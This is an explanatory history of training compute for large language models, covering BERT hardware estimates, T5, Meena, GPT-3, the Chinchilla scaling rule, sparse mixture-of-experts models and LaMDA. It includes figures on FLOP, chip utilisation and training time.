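Dettmers (2018), in *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers (BERT)*, estimated how long the same training would take on GPUs. He assumed that a processor's speed depends on how fast it can fetch pieces of matrices from memory. He calculated that a TPU would fetch 32 MB for a typical multiplication in BERT and a Volta GPU 70 MB, because the TPU works on larger pieces and reloads them less often. The Volta's faster memory makes up only part of the difference, so the fetching takes 52 microseconds on the TPU and 76 on the GPU. Dettmers concluded that 64 Voltas would need 5⅓ days for BERT-large, though his own fetching times imply nearly six. He expected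 his model to be within about 30% of the truth. A reader objected that both matrices would fit in the Volta's on-chip cache, so the GPU would fetch much less from main memory. Dettmers replied that this is very difficult in practice.

Later measurements were more favorable to GPUs. NVIDIA trained BERT-large in under three days on one server with 16 Voltas, while You's team lists 81 hours for 16 TPU v3 chips. On 1,472 Voltas, training took 47 minutes, or about 69,000 chip-minutes, compared with 78,000 for the 76-minute TPU run. The training recipes may have differed, so the small gap means little, but the TPUs had no clear advantage per chip.

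These machines were all very expensive. Lin's team used a cheaper cluster at the Vector Institute in Toronto, with 256 NVIDIA T4 GPUs in 32 servers. It cost about $624,000, while 32 of NVIDIA's high-end servers would have cost $4.8 million to $12.8 million. Its weak point was the 10-gigabit network, which takes more than half a second to send BERT-large's gradient once, even in 16-bit numbers. When the team went from one single-GPU server to two, it gained almost no speed. To reduce the waiting, it sent gradients while the backward pass was still running and synchronised only after every fourth batch. With these changes, 256 GPUs ran 165 times as fast as one.

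Lin and colleagues' training run took 13 days. The 12 days they report is how long an ideal run would have taken. Their model scored only 81 to 83 on SQuAD, compared with 90.9 for Google's. Lin and colleagues suspected badly chosen training settings. In short trials, the loss followed a similar course with and without their speed improvements, which supports that explanation. The run did not reproduce BERT, but it shows that a university-sized cluster could do this much computation in two weeks.

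In 2019 Facebook showed that GPUs could match BERT's quality by using them to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, for much longer. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, put its training at about 2.2 trillion tokens, 16 times their figure for BERT, though that figure appears to count every passage as 512 tokens long. RoBERTa's score of 84.6 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, was the highest by any model until Google's T5.

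BERT's design shows no sign of having been tailored to TPUs either, although Dettmers thought that Devlin's team had chosen its matrix sizes to suit them. The team gave BERT-base the same size as GPT to allow a fair comparison, and BERT-large has the same vector length and number of heads as the big Transformer of 2017, which Google trained on GPUs. TPU pods gave Google's researchers results within days, but a lab with enough Volta GPUs and a good network could have worked at a similar pace.

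### Text in, text out

Google released T5, the "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", in October 2019. BERT needs a new output layer for each kind of task, and it isn't suited to writing translations or summaries. T5 receives text and produces text in every task. For example, the input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." To classify a text, the model writes the label as a word, and to rate the similarity of two sentences, it writes a number such as "2.6". Raffel's team could therefore use one model and one training procedure for every task, which made it easy to compare dozens of design choices.

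T5 also learns by filling in gaps, but it writes out only the missing pieces. This keeps the outputs short and saves computation.

The team had found that repeating a small dataset many times could make the model worse, so longer training required more text. It built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the archive is menus, error messages and other junk, which the team removed with crude rules. For instance, it kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code. About 750 GB of English text remained.

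### How to spend four times the compute

Raffel and colleagues then tested what to do with four times more compute. Their baseline had 220 million parameters and saw 34 billion tokens in pre-training. All the alternatives in this table cost about four times as much:

| Use of the compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| 4 × the steps | 85.3 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
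| 4 × the batch size | 84.6 | 74.6 | 27.1 |
| 2 × the model size, 2 × the steps | 86.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| 4 × the model size | 85.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Four separate models, averaged | 84.8 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

Training a larger model worked better than training the small one for longer. Whether to double both or put everything into size is less clear, because one option scored higher on GLUE and the other on SuperGLUE. The team trained the baseline ten times to see how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.4 on SuperGLUE. The averaged models' gain of 0.4 on that benchmark could easily be chance, although averaging gave the best translations. Larger models also take more computation every time someone fine-tunes or runs them.

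Training with larger batches gave similar results to training for more steps. This is useful to anyone with a pod, which can split a batch four times larger across four times as many chips and finish training in about the same time as the baseline.

### The 11-billion-parameter model

For the final models, Raffel's team went far beyond a factor of four. It trained five sizes on about a trillion tokens each, roughly 30 times as many as the baseline:

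| Parameters | Feed-forward units per layer | Attention heads | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 2,048 | 8 | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 3,072 | 12 | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 4,096 | 16 | 82.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 16,384 | 32 | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 65,536 | 128 | 88.9 |

The largest T5 model almost reached the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE. Together with its smaller versions, it set records on 18 of the 24 measures the team reported, but none in translation. It scored 32.1 BLEU on English–German, compared with a record of 33.8. The team pointed out that it had pre-trained T5 only on English text, while the best translation systems generated extra sentence pairs to train on.

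Some of T5's improvement came from a better training recipe rather than from scale. Training the 220-million-parameter baseline on a trillion tokens raised its score on SuperGLUE's validation data from 71.4 to 73.9. T5's version of the same size, trained on the same amount of text with the better recipe, scored 75.6.

The weights of the largest model take 44 GB at four bytes each, more than one TPU v3 chip can hold, so the team split the model with Mesh-TensorFlow. They also used Adafactor to save memory. According to Patterson and colleagues, the run took 20 days on 512 TPU v3 chips, half a pod. The chips averaged 45.6 TFLOPS, a utilisation of 37%, and performed 4.05 × 10²² FLOP in total. That is about 2,500 times the compute used to train the big Transformer of 2017.

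This figure leaves out the trial runs. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) estimates that one run of the largest model cost well above $1.3 million at list prices and the whole project perhaps $10 million. Both are guesses from before Google published the hardware details, and the larger one assumes two or three full runs and hundreds of small ones. The baseline had a fiftieth of the parameters and trained on about a thirtieth of the tokens, so its pre-training took around 1/1,500 of the final run's computation. Fine-tuning it on all the benchmarks took about three and a half times as much computation as pre-training it. By this rough calculation, a hundred such experiments would add up to nearly a third of the final run's computation.

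### Wide layers for fast multiplication

T5 models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters all have the same number of layers and use word vectors of 1,024 numbers. The larger models get all their extra parameters from wider feed-forward layers and from more, larger attention heads. Feed-forward layers are four times as wide as the word vectors in BERT and 64 times as wide in the largest T5, where they contain about 6.4 billion of the 11 billion parameters.

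Raffel and colleagues said they widened these layers because TPUs and similar chips work most efficiently on big, dense matrix multiplications. This is the clearest example of hardware influencing the design of any of these models. They probably had another reason too. Shazeer, who worked on both projects, had enlarged the Mesh-TensorFlow models of 2018 in the same way, which kept the traffic between cores from growing.

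The explanation applies to accelerators in general, including GPUs, which are also most efficient at large matrix multiplications. It concerns speed, not how well a model learns. In the experiment with four times the compute, Raffel's team had made its larger models mainly by adding layers, and none had feed-forward layers wider than 4,096 units. The team did not compare the very wide model with a deeper one of the same size.

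## Meena, LaMDA and the comparison with GPT-3

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that could talk about any subject. Google trained it for 30 days on a full TPU v3 pod of 1,024 chips. The largest T5 model, from another Google team three months earlier, was more than four times the size but trained for 20 days on half a pod.

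The team collected public conversations from social media and removed messages with links, offensive language or signs that a bot had written them. Each of the remaining 867 million examples paired a reply with up to seven earlier messages. The examples totaled 61 billion tokens, and the team trained Meena to predict the replies one token at a time. The model was an Evolved Transformer, a variant that Google had found by automated search. Its perplexity of 10.2 was slightly better than the 10.7 of the largest ordinary Transformer the team tried.

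The memory of a single core seems to have set Meena's size. Adiwardana's team gave the model as much of each core's 16 GB as possible, which left room for only eight examples per core. The team also saved memory by using Adafactor and a small vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces. These choices suggest plain data parallelism, with a full copy of the model on each core. At four bytes each, the weights alone take 10.4 GB. A larger model was possible, since the T5 team had already split one over several cores.

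According to Patterson and colleagues, the chips averaged 42.3 TFLOPS, or 34% of their peak, and performed 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nearly three times as much as for T5. Adiwardana and colleagues reported that Meena was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 164 passes through the same 61 billion. They seem to have counted every example as 256 tokens long, the model's maximum, although the average is only about 70. Thirty days of one-second steps with 16,384 examples each would be about 49 passes. The true number is probably closer to that, unless the team packed several short examples together.

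### Rating the conversations

To rate Meena, crowd workers chatted with it and judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The overall score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Sense alone would be a poor measure, because a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave sensible replies 70% of the time. Its replies were never specific, so its overall score was 35%.

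People scored 86%, the average of 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity. The basic version of Meena scored 72% and the full version 79%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, both scored 56%.

The team also compared versions of Meena that differed in size, design and training time. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.93). A computer can measure perplexity without human judges, and training reduces it directly. Adiwardana and colleagues therefore suggested that lowering perplexity further might bring a chatbot up to the human score.

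This was a reasonable case for more compute, but the evidence was narrow. All the versions were trained on the same social media conversations, and the team did not know whether the trend would continue below a perplexity of 10.2. The full version scored seven points higher because of changes to how Meena generated replies, with no further training. Two points came from choosing each token from the 40 most likely, and five from a rule against repeating earlier turns. The raters also relied on common sense to spot factual errors, so a plausible falsehood could pass.

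### GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs

OpenAI published GPT-3, a general language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It had trained the model on 10,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs in a Microsoft data centre. According to Patterson and colleagues, the run took 14.8 days and averaged 24.6 TFLOPS per chip, 20% of the peak.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, calculates the compute from the model instead of the machine. For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes twice as much work. That makes six operations:

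6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula leaves out the calculation of attention scores, which usually adds less than 10%.

Google had trained Meena with about a third as much compute as GPT-3 took, though Meena was 67 times smaller. Google's hardware could have trained a much larger model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, and a v3 pod has about 33. At the speed of the Meena run, one pod would have done all of GPT-3's training computation in 84 days, which is a long time to reserve a whole pod, but Google had more than one.

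### Was Meena too small?

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, engineers should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as many tokens. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

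To test this, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

The rule gives a rough idea of what Meena's compute could have bought. If N is the number of parameters and the number of tokens is 20N, then

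FLOP ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N ≈ √(1.12 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 30 billion

The same compute would have suited a model with about 30 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens of text. GPT-3's balance of parameters and tokens was off in the other direction, as its compute would have suited about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

Adiwardana's team could not have followed this rule, because nobody had published it yet. The best-known guidance of 2020, from OpenAI, favoured large models trained on relatively little text. The team also had only a tenth of the dialogue that a 30-billion-parameter model would have needed. But at Meena's size, 61 billion tokens came to 23 per parameter, so a single pass through the data would have satisfied the rule with less than 1% of the compute used to train Meena.

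The value of the remaining 99% depends on how much a model gains from text it has already processed. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test this, as all their runs used less than one full pass. More recent work has. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that tokens in a second pass are worth 87 to 102% as much as new ones. The value then falls, and it falls more slowly when the model trains on more tokens per parameter. They estimate the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

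passes ≈ 2.7 × (total tokens / parameters)^0.24

For Meena, Chai and Xiong's formula gives 15 to 20 passes, depending on whether one starts from 49 passes or 164. The estimate is shaky because they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters and no more than 16 passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) lends some support to Meena's approach by finding that the useful number of passes grows with the amount of text. But even large datasets have a limit, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that further passes eventually add almost nothing or make the model worse through overfitting. Meena did begin to overfit, and the team countered this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

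A small model also takes less computation to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. Meena generated 20 candidate replies for every one it gave, and a model with 30 billion parameters would have needed about 12 times as much computation for each token. Still, dozens of passes through the same conversations were probably a poor use of a pod. The team could have added the web text Google had already collected for T5.

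### Sparse models

In 2020 Google also used full v3 pods for models with far more parameters than Meena. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through all the weights of a feed-forward layer. A sparse model replaces that layer with many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which to use for each token. Adding experts gives the model more parameters but barely changes the computation per token.

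*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used this method for a model with about 600 billion parameters that translates 100 languages into English. In every second layer, the router sends each token to at most two experts. Without constraints, routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, while the others learn little. The team therefore limited the number of tokens per expert and added a penalty for uneven use. If both of a token's experts are full, the token skips the layer.

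Training took 3.1 days according to Patterson and colleagues, or four according to the GShard paper. The team's best dense model had only 2.3 billion parameters, but it took six weeks to train on the same number of chips and translated less well.

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert. Their largest model had about 1.5 trillion parameters and ran for 27 days on a pod with 2,048 cores, one for each expert in a layer. The limit on tokens per expert also suited the hardware, because TPU software requires the size of every array to be fixed in advance. In a smaller test, training failed when the router used the TPUs' bfloat16 format. Fedus and colleagues fixed this by using 32-bit numbers inside the router only, with no measurable loss of speed.

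This table uses Patterson and colleagues' figures, with utilisation calculated from them:

| | Parameters (billions) | Used per token | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 100% | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 34% | 1.12 × 10²³ |
| GShard | 619 | 0.25% | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 39% | 1.33 × 10²² |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 0.10% | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 28% | 8.22 × 10²² |
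| GPT-3 | 175 | 100% | 10,000 V100 | 14.8 | 20% | 3.14 × 10²³ |

Comparing parameter counts is misleading when one model is sparse and the other dense. The largest Switch Transformer has almost 600 times as many parameters as Meena, but it uses only about 1.5 billion of them for each token and took less compute to train. Even among sparse models, the one with more parameters isn't always better. Fedus's team built a version with 395 billion parameters that does seven times as much computation per passage as the largest model. After the same number of training steps, the smaller model had the better perplexity, 2.74 compared with 2.84.

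The extra parameters were still useful. The largest model had a lower perplexity than an 11-billion-parameter T5, which scored 2.99, and used a seventh of the computation per passage. But the extra parameters take up memory. At four bytes each, 1.5 trillion weights occupy about 6 terabytes, so just storing a model like this takes hundreds of chips.

### LaMDA

Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in 2021, and Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described it in *LaMDA* in January 2022. Like Meena, it was a dense model, but it had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many. Its training data, unlike Meena's, included web pages as well as dialogue, and came to 2.81 trillion tokens.

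The largest pre-training run took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the same number as for Meena. The chips ran at 56.5% of their peak speed of 123 TFLOPS:

1,024 × 123 × 10¹² × 0.565 × 57.7 × 86,400 ≈ 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP

Training LaMDA took 13% more computation than training GPT-3, on about a tenth as many chips. The run lasted almost four times as long, and each TPU did nearly three times as much computation per second as each of OpenAI's GPUs. The team split the model using GSPMD, a successor to GShard's software, which can divide arrays along two dimensions at once.

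Sources disagree on how much text LaMDA processed. Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion, with 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, but the chips would have had to run at 88% of their peak to do that much computation in 57.7 days, which is hardly plausible. Thoppilan's figure for compute implies about 430 billion tokens. By any of these counts, the team used less than a quarter of its text. Chinchilla's rule would have favoured a model with about 54 billion parameters trained on over a trillion tokens, and Google had enough text for that.

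Sources also differ on which chips Google used for LaMDA. Wang and Selvan (2021) wrote in a Google blog post that June that the company was using TPU v4 pods to develop LaMDA, while Thoppilan and colleagues state that the largest pre-training run used v3. Both can be true if Google used v4 for other experiments or versions.

### What scale did not fix

Thoppilan's team trained LaMDA in three sizes, with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, and had crowd workers rate the replies. Larger models gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, as the Meena results had suggested. They also made more claims that reliable sources supported, perhaps because they could memorise more facts, but they stayed far behind people with a search engine. Safety, which covered harmful advice and unfair bias among other things, hardly improved with size. The team had expected this, because pre-training teaches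 a model to imitate text that contains both safe and unsafe examples.

Fine-tuning helped with all of these. For safety, crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, sometimes trying to provoke bad replies, and other workers marked which replies broke the team's rules. LaMDA learned to predict both these ratings and ratings of quality. It can then generate several candidate replies, discard those likely to be unsafe, and pick the best of the rest.

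The team taught LaMDA to look up factual claims. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. It searched for the two names, found no support, and replaced the claim with a sourced remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement. After fine-tuning, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. LaMDA still scored well below people on safety and factual support.

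These gains took little computing power, and their main expense was human labour. The team estimated that the large pre-training run caused 25.2 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with about 0.7 tonnes for all the fine-tuning and smaller models together.

Google did not release Meena or LaMDA widely at first, and the LaMDA paper gives some of the likely reasons. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe for later products, not a finished version. They warned that it could still produce rare but harmful replies that their testers had not found, and that people might use such a convincing chatbot to deceive or impersonate others. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a test, about 30% of its replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source. The executives who decided on a release may have had other concerns.

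In 2022, as Google moved its largest training runs to TPU v4, it presented PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much as LaMDA.
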